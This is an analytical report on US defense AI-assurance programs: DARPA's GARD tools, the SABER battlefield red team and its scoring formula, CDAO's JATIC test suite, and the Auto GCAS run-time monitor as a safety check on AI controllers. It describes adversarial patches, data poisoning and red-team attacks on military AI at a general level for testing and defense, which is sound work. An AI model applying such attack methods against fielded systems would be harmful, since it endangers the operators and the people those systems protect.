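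Draper also said that practice was ahead of theory. Encryption designers can calculate how much security a longer key adds, but he said AI had no equivalent. This was a large gap for a program meant to guarantee robustness. Without such a theory, a program office can test whether a defense survives certain attacks, but it can't tell how much harder an enemy would have to work to break it.

In March 2024 Turek described GARD's defenses as state of the art, but even the best available defense may fail too often for a weapon. Neither he nor Draper gave scores against the 2019 targets in these interviews, and DARPA's public program page, *GARD*, lists tools but no scores. Judging by the managers' accounts, GARD improved defenses and the ways of testing them, but it didn't produce a defense that its manager expected to last.

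### The four public tools

DARPA released a set of tools in December 2021. Draper was following the example of cryptography, where designers publish their methods so that others can try to break them. He thought the same openness would improve AI defenses.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a software library of attacks and defenses for developers. It covers attempts to fool a finished model, poison its training data, copy it, or extract information about the data it learned from. ART predates GARD. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* credits IBM with the original library, and Draper told the magazine that GARD "made it better". Most of the algorithms GARD contributed through ART came from GARD's university teams.

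Draper hoped that ART would become a standard. He argued that if many developers used the same interfaces, they could download a new defense soon after somebody wrote it. ART had already become a "graduated" project of a Linux foundation for open-source AI, which he said reflected its activity and growing number of users. This status is evidence of wide interest, but it doesn't show how many users worked on military systems.

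Armory is for people who test AI, including models their organization bought from someone else. Two Six Technologies, a defense contractor, developed it as a testbed that can run the same attacks on different defenses under the same conditions. It uses ART for many of the attacks and adds scenarios and data from MITRE. A tester can change a scenario and run it again, which helps show whether a defense works in general or only in the original setup.

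The other two outputs support such tests. APRICOT is a dataset for studying how well printed patches fool software that detects objects in real scenes. It lets researchers repeat one another's experiments on physical attacks, which are otherwise hard to reproduce. Google Research supplied a set of defenses it knew to be broken, which DARPA called "test dummies". Researchers practice finding the faults in these before they judge their own defenses. This addresses the overconfidence DARPA had described, but only among people who choose to do the exercises.

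DARPA did not intend to keep funding this work. Draper said he expected IBM to continue ART and Two Six to continue Armory after 2024, and hoped an international community would form around both. He was due to leave DARPA within about half a year, before the program ended.

### From GARD to CDAO

In 2023 Two Six Technologies began a version of Armory for JATIC, CDAO's test suite. The company explained in *Armory open-source strategy*, a document for JATIC's leaders, that it had started with an exact copy of the GARD version, had expected the two to "diverge radically", and had since seen them do so.

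The JATIC version was at first closed to the public because CDAO had not decided how to handle open-source software. Two Six proposed to release it by the end of 2023 as the next version of Armory. The company would support the GARD version until that program ended, but expected to make few changes beyond fixing bugs. It would publish the main copy of the new code openly, and JATIC's internal server would mirror that copy. Outsiders could suggest changes, but only Two Six staff could accept them.

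The new version is a library that engineers can call from their own test programs. Two Six Technologies' *Armory-library* describes it as the successor to the GARD software and acknowledges two contracts, one from DARPA and one from the Army for JATIC. Based on their numbers, the contracts date from fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2023. So Armory already had another funder when DARPA's money was running out, and the same company was still developing it.

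In March 2024, Turek said that some of GARD's tools had been "provided to CDAO". DefenseScoop, reporting his statement, wrote that DARPA had transitioned "newly developed defensive capabilities". For Armory, "provided" was an understatement, because the contractor had been rebuilding it for JATIC since the previous year. But Turek did not list what CDAO had received, so it is unclear which defenses, if any, were included.

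IBM worked with JATIC on a similar extension of its own toolbox, the Hardened Extension of ART (HEART). According to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, a page for a talk at the DATAWorks conference, IBM designed HEART with an emphasis on military uses such as drones and surveillance, and aligned it with open-source standards so that testers could combine it with other kinds of evaluation. GARD had left out military data, so this kind of work had to wait for a later customer.

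### Did only the measuring tools transition?

The outcomes so far suggest that, at the *maintained* level, GARD's measuring tools generally moved into the Defense Department and its defenses did not, although ART contains both measuring tools and defenses.

| Output | Purpose | Highest level shown publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Armory | Measuring | Maintained, under the Army contract for JATIC |
| ART and HEART | Measuring and defending | ART released; HEART probably maintained, since IBM made it with JATIC |
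| APRICOT | Data for measuring | Released |
| Google's broken defenses | Training for testers | Released |
| New defenses and theory | Defending | Released, as papers and as code in ART |

A GARD defense may have reached CDAO or a military contractor as part of ART without any public record. But there is no sign that CDAO turned any particular defense into a product of its own, as it did with Armory.

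The difference has practical causes. Armory, like the saliency library, works on a finished model, whereas adopting a defense may require the developer to retrain the model, accept lower accuracy on ordinary images and repeat earlier tests. New attacks can also make a defense obsolete, while a testbed becomes more useful when its maintainers add them.

DARPA's contracts may do as much as the technology to explain why the testbed transitioned and the defenses did not. DARPA required the testbed's developer to deliver something "in a form usable by other organizations" that was ready for transition by the final phase, and to maintain a library of attacks and defenses. It asked the defense teams for working implementations, analysis and publications. Because DARPA hired one group to build a product and the others mainly to do research, GARD can't show whether a well-supported defense would also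 have transitioned.

There is no public record of any of these tools being used, such as a program rejecting a model because of an Armory result. DARPA's next program in this area gives some reason to doubt that such tests had become routine for fielded systems.

### SABER, a red team for battlefield AI

In March 2025, a year after Turek's statement, DARPA announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). The program is meant to form a red team, which will imitate an enemy to expose weaknesses in battlefield AI. Its manager, Army Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that nobody had fully explored how an adversary could combine different attacks to cause real harm.

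Bastian (2025) put the premise more strongly in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation to bidders. He wrote that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "are unknown" and that the department had no AI red-teaming under operational conditions. He added that it lacked adequate tools, procedures, test ranges, and guidelines for certifying such teams. The slide that lists these gaps credits one of its pictures to ART's documentation site, so Bastian evidently knew of the toolbox and still considered the available tools inadequate. He was making the case for a new program, and secret tests would not appear in a public presentation, but his account still makes it unlikely that GARD's software was by then a standard part of operational testing.

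The vulnerability of fielded systems is unknown, but it isn't necessarily worse than laboratory tests suggest. DARPA's 2025 call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, described laboratory results as an upper bound on how well attacks work. Researchers often give themselves complete access to a model and control over every pixel. In the field, an attacker has to get access first, and glare, weather or a change in viewing angle can spoil a patch. However, in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that testers had concentrated too much on the model. Testing the model alone would miss attacks on the sensors, the data links or the data used for retraining.

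SABER divides the work among several groups:

- Companies and other researchers develop attack methods, which may involve physical objects, computer intrusion or interference with sensors.
- One contractor combines the methods into a single toolkit.
- A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and assesses the damage.
- Other research teams supply the systems under attack.

The red team gets no passwords or copies of the models beforehand. It has to affect the vehicle through the vehicle's AI, so hacking directly into the steering does not count. The program covers AI that interprets data, such as software that recognizes objects, but not generative models.

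One nine-month exercise targets a self-driving ground vehicle and another targets drones with rotors. Each includes four week-long experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. The red team tries to slow the ground vehicle down and to make the drones fail in missions such as reconnaissance. In the first experiment it uses only existing tools, which sets a baseline for the new ones. This design is sensible, but the team will also gain practice against the same vehicle, which may explain some of any improvement. The published plan has no second team that practices without the new tools for comparison.

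DARPA will score the red team with this formula:

effectiveness = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The three θ values are weights that add up to 1. DARPA expects the score to rise 10, 20 and 40 percent above the baseline in the later experiments.

Suppose that P has a weight of 0.5, and T and C have weights of 0.25 each. An attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 12 kilometers an hour, so P is 0.6, and both T and C are 0.4. The score is 1 / (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 2. If the team later achieves the same slowdown with T and C at 0.1 each, the score rises to 1 / 0.35, or 2.86. That 43 percent increase is enough to meet the final target, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. An attack that needs fewer resources is more dangerous because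 more enemies can attempt it, but an officer deciding whether to deploy the vehicle would still need to see P separately.

### SABER's intended users and progress

SABER is closer to military users than GARD was. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) names three intended recipients: the Pentagon's office for operational testing, an Army office responsible for simulation and training, and U.S. Cyber Command. Bastian later described all three as partners and added the National Security Agency. The systems are also more realistic. DARPA's *SABER* describes them as vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years. In a question to DARPA, a bidder identified the ground vehicle as RACER, a DARPA program on off-road driving, and the agency did not correct this.

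SABER also has a narrower scope than GARD, whose central goal was to develop defenses. DARPA told bidders that SABER "is not interested in defense", and it is paying only for measurement. The red team will share what it learns with the teams that built the systems, but a program office that learns of a serious weakness will have to find the money and the people to fix it.

Work started later than planned. DARPA had told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) dates BAE Systems' $3.9 million award to February 1, 2026. Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million the same day, according to BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*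 (2026) reported that more contracts might follow. HigherGov (2026) lists 51 bids for the work and gives January 31, 2028, as the end of BAE's contract.

If DARPA keeps to its 24-month schedule, counted from the award date, the ground exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. Three of the four ground experiments would be over by December 2026. No results appear to be public, so SABER has not yet visibly reached any of the four levels.

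That may not change even if SABER succeeds. Much of the work is secret, and researchers need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. GARD's managers released their tools publicly, which left a record that outsiders could follow from one contract to the next. The operational testing office could adopt SABER's toolkit and require program offices to let SABER's red team test their systems, yet leave no comparable public record.

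## The Pentagon AI office's test suite, JATIC

GARD's testbed Armory and the XAITK saliency library began in separate DARPA programs, but both later received funding from CDAO's test suite, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). JATIC is the department's most deliberate attempt to collect research on AI assurance and turn it into maintained software. It has done this for several tools, but there is much less evidence that military programs rely on them. Since early 2025, CDAO has also lost senior staff, moved lower in the Pentagon hierarchy and changed its name.

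### Why CDAO wanted a shared suite

CDAO's test and evaluation directorate asked industry for prototypes on November 21, 2022. Bennet (2022), in *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation*, reported that the prototypes were to test computer vision models, which classify whole images or detect objects within them.

The directorate explained its reasoning in a February 2024 briefing, CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, which placed JATIC between researchers and the services' program offices. The researchers had advanced methods, often for military data that commercial firms don't handle. The program offices were eager to use AI but lacked the expertise, and nobody was investing in testing on their behalf. JATIC would move existing work on AI testing into the department "by increasing maturity and usability".

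CDAO had some evidence that program offices wanted this. It quoted a report on demand that surveyed programs and found "widespread interest" in department-wide test infrastructure. Programs were already paying for their own test resources but consistently wanted central support as well. JATIC therefore started with evidence of demand, which XAI had lacked. However, CDAO did not state how many programs had taken part, and a program manager can welcome a free central service without planning to base a decision on it.

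The briefing names three problems:

- The department's AI testers lacked experience and knowledge of the field.
- Tools were difficult to scale across different computing environments, platforms and missions.
- There were too few tools for testing under operationally realistic conditions.

JATIC's software deals most directly with scaling. CDAO was also writing guidance to bring testers without machine learning expertise to "an ~80-90% solution".

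CDAO limited JATIC to testing models, not the complete systems that contain them. It reasoned that one set of model tests can serve many missions, while later stages of testing require knowledge of the particular mission. This was a sensible way to spend a small budget, but it leaves out much of what can go wrong. A model that reliably recognizes trucks in a laboratory may still be useless if the data link delays its alerts by a minute or the operator has learned to ignore them. CDAO covered such problems in written frameworks on systems integration, human use and operational testing. Its *Testing and Evaluation* page lists them beside JATIC, along with a framework on testing models.

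### How separate libraries run together

The tools came from different developers, who represented images, labels and model outputs in different ways. To connect 6 tools to 10 models separately, engineers would have to build 60 connections. With a shared standard, they would need only one adapter for each tool and each model, or 16 in total.

JATIC's standard is a software library called Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering (MAITE). JATIC's *MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering)* describes it as a library for testing supervised models, which learn from labeled examples. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2025) documents five protocols, which are descriptions of what a piece of software must be able to do:

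| Protocol | Its job in a test |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Holds the test items |
| DataLoader | Supplies the items in batches |
| Augmentation | Changes a batch, for example by blurring the images |
| Model | Takes a batch of images and returns its answers |
| Metric | Compares the answers with the correct ones and computes a score |

Each item has an input, such as an image; a target, which is the correct answer; and metadata, such as the time and altitude at which a drone took the picture. The protocols have different versions for different problems, because the target in image classification is a single label, while in object detection it is a set of labeled boxes.

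A model satisfies the standard if it has the required functions, with the required inputs and outputs. The contractor that built it doesn't have to rewrite its internal code, or even use the same mathematical software as the tester. MAITE depends on only two other packages, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Welcome to MAITE's documentation!*. That helps on military networks, where each new package may need separate security approval.

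Developers had to adapt older tools. For object detection, XAITK's developers considered either replacing the library's existing interface with the new protocol or writing a wrapper to translate between the two, according to the library's *JATIC* page. A wrapper doesn't affect the library's civilian users, but someone has to update it whenever the interface or the protocol changes.

### The tools and their origins

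CDAO's briefing lists 11 tools and marks five as existing open-source software. The other six were presumably new, or at least new to the public.

| Tool | Purpose | Developer | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Attacks and defenses | IBM | IBM, with additions from DARPA's GARD |
| Armory | Testing models under attack | Two Six Technologies | DARPA's GARD |
| XAI Toolkit (XAITK) | Saliency maps | Kitware | DARPA's XAI |
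| Natural Robustness Toolkit | Simulating realistic image changes | Kitware | Research with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency |
| rAI Toolbox | Altering data to test robustness | MIT | Existing open source |
| Nebari | Shared platform for data science | Quansight | Existing open source |
| Dataset analysis metrics library | Similarity, drift and complexity of datasets | ARiA | Apparently new |
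| jatic toolbox | Common protocols, evidently the forerunner of MAITE | MIT | Apparently new |
| Terminus | Splitting data for training and testing | MORSE Corp | Apparently new |
| RealLabel | Finding likely errors in labels | MORSE Corp | Apparently new |
| Gradient | Producing test reports in PowerPoint | MORSE Corp | Apparently new |

DARPA had thus paid for all or part of three of the 11 tools. All three had reached the *released* level before CDAO adopted them, which suggests that open publication made adoption easier. But public code was probably not enough, since in each case CDAO worked with a company that had already been developing the tool. No DARPA university team is listed as the developer of a tool, although the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and XAITK still contain code from such teams.

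Much of the rest is ordinary software that DARPA would have had little reason to fund, such as a program that makes PowerPoint slides. But testers have to brief program managers, and a tool that prepares the briefing may do more for adoption than a better attack algorithm.

CDAO also offered a complete platform, RAVEN, to organizations that lacked the software to store, run and compare models. RAVEN packaged open-source components that a test team could install on a commercial cloud, its own servers or a single machine. Teams that already had a commercial platform could call the JATIC libraries from it.

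### The Natural Robustness Toolkit

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) deals with changes that occur without an adversary, such as the blur and noise that appear when a drone flies higher or carries a cheaper camera. GARD, by contrast, studied changes designed to do as much damage as possible. Kitware developed NRTK from earlier research on how well human and machine vision agree, which it did with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the agency that analyzes satellite and aerial imagery.

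A tester could just apply the same blur to every image, but it would be hard to relate the result to a real camera. NRTK can use a model of the sensor instead. In simplified form, sensor models of this kind compute a new image y from a sharp original x:

y = D(h ∗ x) + n

Here h describes how the lens, the air and any vibration spread a single point of light, and ∗ applies this spreading to every point in the image. D resamples the result to the number of pixels the simulated camera would record, and n is the noise its electronics would add. The tester chooses physical quantities, such as altitude and focal length, and the software calculates how they change the image.

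Altitude shows why this matters. For a camera that points straight down, the width of ground covered by one pixel is:

ground distance per pixel = altitude × pixel spacing / focal length

A camera with pixels 4 micrometers apart and a focal length of 40 millimeters covers 10 centimeters of ground per pixel from an altitude of 1,000 meters, so a 6-meter truck spans 60 pixels. From 3,000 meters, each pixel covers 30 centimeters and the truck spans 20 pixels.

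The simulation can't add detail, so the tester needs original photographs sharper than the ones the fielded camera will take. The results also depend on how well the sensor model matches the real sensor. Kitware describes NRTK's image changes as validated, but a program with an unusual camera would still have to compare some simulated images with real ones.

NRTK connects to the rest of the suite through MAITE. *JATIC Interoperability*, in NRTK's documentation, explains how to present each image change as a MAITE augmentation, so that the same test program can run a blur from NRTK or a change from another library.

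### One test from dataset to report

OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools*, a 2026 guide, arranges the tools in the order a tester might use them, first on the dataset, then on the model, then on the stored results. The hypothetical case below follows that order. An Army office is considering a model that finds trucks in drone photographs. The drone will fly at 3,000 meters with the camera described above, and the office requires the model to find at least 80 percent of the trucks. The contractor has supplied 5,000 labeled photographs, taken with the same camera from 500 meters.

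1. **Clean the data.** A library called DataEval finds 300 near-duplicates and 100 damaged files. The tester removes them, leaving 4,600 photographs. Without this step, the duplicates would make some scenes count twice.
2. **Look for bias.** In 95 percent of the photographs that contain a truck, the truck is on a paved road. A model could score well by looking for roads, so the tester asks for photographs of trucks in fields.
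3. **Check feasibility.** DataEval estimates the irreducible error, which is the share of mistakes that even the best possible model would make on this data. If some images are too ambiguous for anyone to label correctly, a requirement of 99 percent may be impossible to meet.
4. **Check for shift.** The tester compares the contractor's training photographs with recent ones from the region where the drone will fly. If one set shows summer and the other snow, good results on the first say little about the second.
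5. **Run the model on simulated altitudes.** NRTK turns the photographs into versions from 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 meters, and a MAITE metric scores the model on each.
6. **Examine the failures.** XAITK produces saliency maps for trucks that the model found at 2,000 meters but missed at 3,000. Kitware has suggested this combination as a way to explain failures in robustness tests.
7. **Store and report the results.** A database keeps each run, so the tester can put the same questions to next year's version of the model. Gradient turns the results into slides.

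Step 5 might produce this table:

| Altitude | Length of a truck in the image | Trucks found |
|---|---|---|
| 500 meters (original) | 120 pixels | 94% |
| 1,000 meters | 60 pixels | 92% |
| 2,000 meters | 30 pixels | 85% |
| 3,000 meters | 20 pixels | 61% |

The contractor could truthfully advertise 94 percent, but the model fails the requirement at the planned altitude. The office could reject the model, fly the drone lower or buy a different lens. With a focal length of 80 millimeters, a truck seen from 3,000 meters would span 40 pixels, more than it does from 2,000 meters with the original lens. The office would need a flight test before relying on the new lens, because haze or a poor data link could still degrade the real images.

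A program office that made its choice this way would bring JATIC to the *used* level.

### Who has used it

There is no public account of a named military program relying on JATIC for a decision, and no published count of its users. The closest evidence is trials, plans and general statements.

CDAO said in its 2024 briefing that it had given test support to various AI programs, but it did not name them or report which tools it had used. It drew practical lessons from this work, for example that a program will almost certainly divide its training and test data badly at first and should therefore keep some data in reserve. According to its abstract, the June 2024 conference presentation *Overview of the CDAO JATIC program* (Elliot and Mehmood, 2024) would cover lessons from testing "critical AI systems", including how to connect AI to older equipment. That subject is outside JATIC's scope,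 so at least some of this testing must have gone beyond the suite.

MITRE offered a student project in which participants would "use or evaluate" the JATIC tools and judge their usability and relevance. This is trial use, which suggests that the developers were still looking for feedback. A Department of War description still online in July 2026 lists the intended users as the department's programs, research laboratories, industry and universities, but includes no examples.

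Some use may not be publicly visible, because in 2024 CDAO distributed its current tools through a server open only to people with military or other government email addresses, or addresses at certain government-sponsored research centers. But CDAO was asking other offices to adopt the suite, so it had reasons to publicize a success. JATIC therefore belongs at the *maintained* level, at least for the tools whose contracts are public. There is no evidence yet that it has reached the next level.

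### What happened to CDAO

In February 2025, the office's organization chart still included a deputy for acquisition and assurance, and a separate Responsible AI team under the deputy for policy (CDAO, 2025). Bonnie Evangelista, the acting deputy for acquisition and assurance, left that spring, as did the deputies for mission analytics and for advanced command and control, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart*. CDAO had not publicly named replacements when the article appeared, and one official described the organization as "clearly in crisis". A defense official replied that many of the personnel changes were meant to match staff to the office's functions.

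CDAO then closed its chief technology officer's directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of 'efficiencies'* quoted a CDAO official who expected "minimal mission impact" because the other directorates had their own technical staff. The official would not say where the directorate's people and projects had gone. The February chart showed assurance in a different part of the office, so the closure may not have affected JATIC directly.

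On August 14, 2025, the deputy secretary of defense placed CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. CDAO (2025) said the change would speed up the adoption of AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) called it "an effective demotion" and quoted Jack Shanahan, the first director of the JAIC, who thought the military would conclude that AI "isn't a priority". Radha Plumb, who had led CDAO until January 2025, and Horowitz argued in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025) that CDAO's work would now have to go through slower budget and administrative procedures. A defense official told MeriTalk that the move would add no layers of review. In May 2026, Andrew Mapes, CDAO's acting second-in-command, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move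 had allowed the office to work much faster.

Both sides were mainly discussing how quickly troops would get AI, but the move also affects assurance research. DARPA and CDAO now answer to the same under secretary, so a tool passing from one to the other stays in the same chain of command. The deputy secretary's memorandum listed closer integration of research, engineering and deployment among its aims. The move could make it easier to bring DARPA's next assurance tools into JATIC. It doesn't help with the harder step of getting tools from JATIC into weapon programs, because the research office has little control over what the services buy.

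### The assurance budget

CDAO also had a budget line for Responsible AI, its term for work on making military AI safe, reliable and lawful. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* summarizes what the line paid for. The main product was the Responsible AI Toolkit, which contained guidance and tools, with modules for particular uses such as autonomous weapons and generative AI. The toolkit was separate from MIT's rAI Toolbox, the software library in JATIC. The line also covered a website called the AI Assurance Portal, standard forms for documenting datasets and models, and technical support for a program that tested the most advanced AI models for weaknesses.

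The toolkit reached the *released* level, and its budget line kept it *maintained* for some time. Its developers planned to refine it through pilots with American and allied military organizations. Those pilots could have led to real use, but HigherGov's summary names no program that changed a decision because of the toolkit.

The budget line had $12.4 million in fiscal 2023, $13.0 million in fiscal 2024 and $9.3 million in fiscal 2025. The department requested nothing for fiscal 2026. According to HigherGov, the department was consolidating and realigning the work, and planned to pass key parts of it to other CDAO directorates. Some of the work may therefore have continued after the line ended.

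The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026), the official list of research budget lines, confirms that the money did not return. It also shows how thoroughly the department rearranged CDAO's research accounts. Amounts are in millions of dollars:

| Budget line | Fiscal 2025, actual | Fiscal 2026, total | Fiscal 2027, request |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO Activities (Responsible AI) | 8.9 | None | None |
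| CDAO demonstration and validation | 330.3 | 14.1 | 11.2 |
| Alpha-1 Development Activities | 48.5 | 645.9 | 1,469.8 |
| Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities | None | 387.2 | 481.8 |

Alpha-1 is the budget line most likely to fund assurance now. HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities* lists test and evaluation tools and the adoption of Responsible AI among Alpha-1's purposes, along with data labeling, computing and generative AI. The other large line is less likely, because HigherGov's *Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities* describes spending on data platforms, analytics and a secure network and doesn't mention tools for testing AI.

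JATIC's funding for fiscal 2026 and 2027 is unclear because it has no separate line in the R-1 and HigherGov's summaries give no figure for it. The sums are probably small enough to overlook easily. Kitware's $2.2 million award would be about a third of one percent of Alpha-1's total for fiscal 2026. A tool in such a large account could benefit from the account's growth, but it could also lose its funding without any visible change in the budget, whereas the end of the Responsible AI line was visible.

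### Leadership priorities in 2026

CDAO's new chief, Cameron Stanley, did not mention JATIC or AI assurance when he described the office's work to a House subcommittee on May 14, 2026. In his prepared testimony, *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), he discussed testing mainly as part of development. He wrote that CDAO and its partners were testing software for drone swarms, and that the department could offer companies the chance "to test and refine systems in live environments". Such trials can improve a product quickly, but they do not necessarily produce independent evidence that it is safe to field. Producing that evidence was the purpose of CDAO's assurance team in 2024.

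The omission doesn't prove that CDAO had abandoned JATIC, because a short statement to Congress tends to concentrate on the largest programs. But CDAO's most visible AI products had moved away from the kind JATIC was built to test. Stanley gave user numbers for the products he did discuss, including more than 1.2 million for GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial generative AI. He said those users had deployed over 60,000 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. JATIC began with models that recognize objects in images, and MAITE supports supervised learning, so most of the suite would be of little help in testing those agents.

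CDAO moved all its public resources to a new website, SI.mil, when it took its new name on November 13, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that within two weeks experts were urging the Pentagon to publish more of the information about the office that CDAO used to provide.

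## Automatic ground collision avoidance and run-time safety monitors

A run-time monitor is software that checks whether a vehicle in operation is about to cross a safety limit and, if so, hands control to a simpler fallback that engineers already trust. JATIC's tools, by contrast, test a model before it is deployed. Air Force F-16 fighters have carried a run-time monitor called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) since 2014. It pulls the aircraft out of a dive when the pilot fails to, and it is the clearest case of an assurance method that reached the *fielded* level. Its designers meant it to catch human mistakes, but test crews have since relied on the same idea to let AI agents fly a fighter jet.

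### Thirty years of development

F-16 pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. They may black out in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that these accidents account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

The Air Force first tried to prevent ground collisions with warnings. Burns, whose team worked on Auto GCAS, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 had received six warning systems and its accident rate per flight hour had not changed. A warning can't save an unconscious pilot, and many warnings came so early that conscious pilots ignored them or switched the systems off.

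An automatic system took much longer to develop. According to *NASA Pioneers Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Mark Skoog, NASA's principal investigator, traced it to a project that NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) began in the mid-1980s. More research followed in 1997 and 1998. Flight tests on an F-16D began in 2009, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Edwards Air Force Base counted more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in a 2010 demonstration project. The Air Force started installing the system in late 2014, nearly thirty years after the research began, which is many times as long as a typical DARPA program.

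By about 2019, more than 600 American F-16s had Auto GCAS. The F-35 began receiving it that year, seven years earlier than planned, according to the Air Force Test Center. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the Navy would start putting it on two more types of jet.

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings sounded, and the instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

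The number of such saves has risen slowly. After a save in July 2020, AFRL reported a total of 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, and its *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. In December 2026 Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, put the total at 12 F-16s and at least 13 pilots, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). An undated Lockheed Martin page has the same numbers, so the total may be out of date. All these counts come from the system's developers, but they refer to particular aircraft that did not crash, which is far better evidence than exists so far for any JATIC tool.

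The cost is harder to establish. Galaor said Israel would pay tens of millions of dollars to equip its F-16s. In its account of the system, Lockheed Martin gives projected savings but not the program's cost. It expects newer versions, which also prevent collisions between aircraft, to save 34 aircraft, 25 pilots and $2.3 billion over 15 years. That is about $68 million per aircraft, so saving one or two aircraft might cover a contract like Israel's.

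### The parts of a run-time monitor

Hobbs and colleagues use Auto GCAS as their main example of a general design known as the Simplex architecture. It has four parts:

| Part | Job | In Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | Flies the mission | The pilot |
| Monitor | Predicts whether the fallback would still succeed | Software that compares the predicted recovery path with a digital map of the terrain |
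| Fallback controller | Brings the system back to safety | A roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up |
| Switching rule | Determines which controller is in charge | The recovery starts when its predicted path, plus a buffer, touches the terrain, and ends once the aircraft will clear it |

The monitor has to look ahead because a system can be within its limits but certain to exceed them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't be stopped in time. A state is safe only if the fallback can keep the system within its limits from that point on.

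In simplified form, the software repeats these steps many times a second:

1. Take the command u that the primary controller wants to carry out, and predict the aircraft's state an instant later.
2. Simulate the fallback from that state.
3. If the simulated path stays within the limits and ends somewhere safe, carry out u.
4. Otherwise, start the fallback now.

In symbols, the software accepts u only if

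φ(t) ∈ C for every t from 0 to T, and φ(T) ∈ B

Here φ(t) is the aircraft's state t seconds into the simulated fallback, and T is the length of the simulation. C is the set of all states within the limits, such as every position above the terrain. B is a smaller set of states in which the aircraft can stay safe indefinitely, such as a steady circle at a safe height.

The software accepts a command only after checking that the fallback will still work afterward. When it rejects a command, it can use the fallback it checked one step earlier. The aircraft therefore always has a working fallback, provided it had one at the start.

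This safety proof does not depend on how the primary controller works, so engineers can replace one neural network with another without repeating it, as long as the monitor, the fallback and the switching rule stay the same. This is the design's main attraction for AI, because nobody yet knows how to prove much about a large neural network. Hobbs and colleagues call the design a "near-term certification path" and cite an industry standard from ASTM for using it on uncrewed aircraft. They add that some confidence in the primary controller is still necessary.

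The guarantee depends on how accurate the predictions are. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and stored terrain data, and a real aircraft never behaves exactly like its mathematical model, so the designers add a safety buffer. A monitor also adds parts that can fail and software that an enemy can attack. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one where a simple, fully tested controller would do the job.

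### A worked recovery

Consider a hypothetical F-16 flying at 250 meters per second in a 30-degree dive over flat ground. The fallback is a 5 g pull-up, in which the wings produce lift equal to five times the aircraft's weight. Gravity cancels roughly one of these five, which leaves four to bend the flight path upward. The aircraft follows part of a circle with this radius:

r = v² / (g(n − 1)) = 250² / (9.81 × 4) ≈ 1,590 meters

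Here v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and n is the lift divided by the weight. Before the aircraft is level, it loses this much height:

r × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 213 meters

The pull-up can't begin instantly, because the aircraft may first have to roll level and the lift takes time to build up. Suppose this takes 1.5 seconds. The aircraft is descending at 250 × sin 30°, or 125 meters per second, so the delay costs another 188 meters. Altogether it needs about 401 meters. (The formula slightly overstates gravity's effect early in the pull-up. A more exact calculation gives 210 meters instead of 213.)

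The same calculation for other dives shows why an alarm at one fixed height would work badly:

| Dive angle | Height lost during the delay | Height lost in the pull-up | Latest height to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 65 m | 24 m | 89 m |
| 30 degrees | 188 m | 213 m | 401 m |
| 60 degrees | 325 m | 796 m | 1,121 m |

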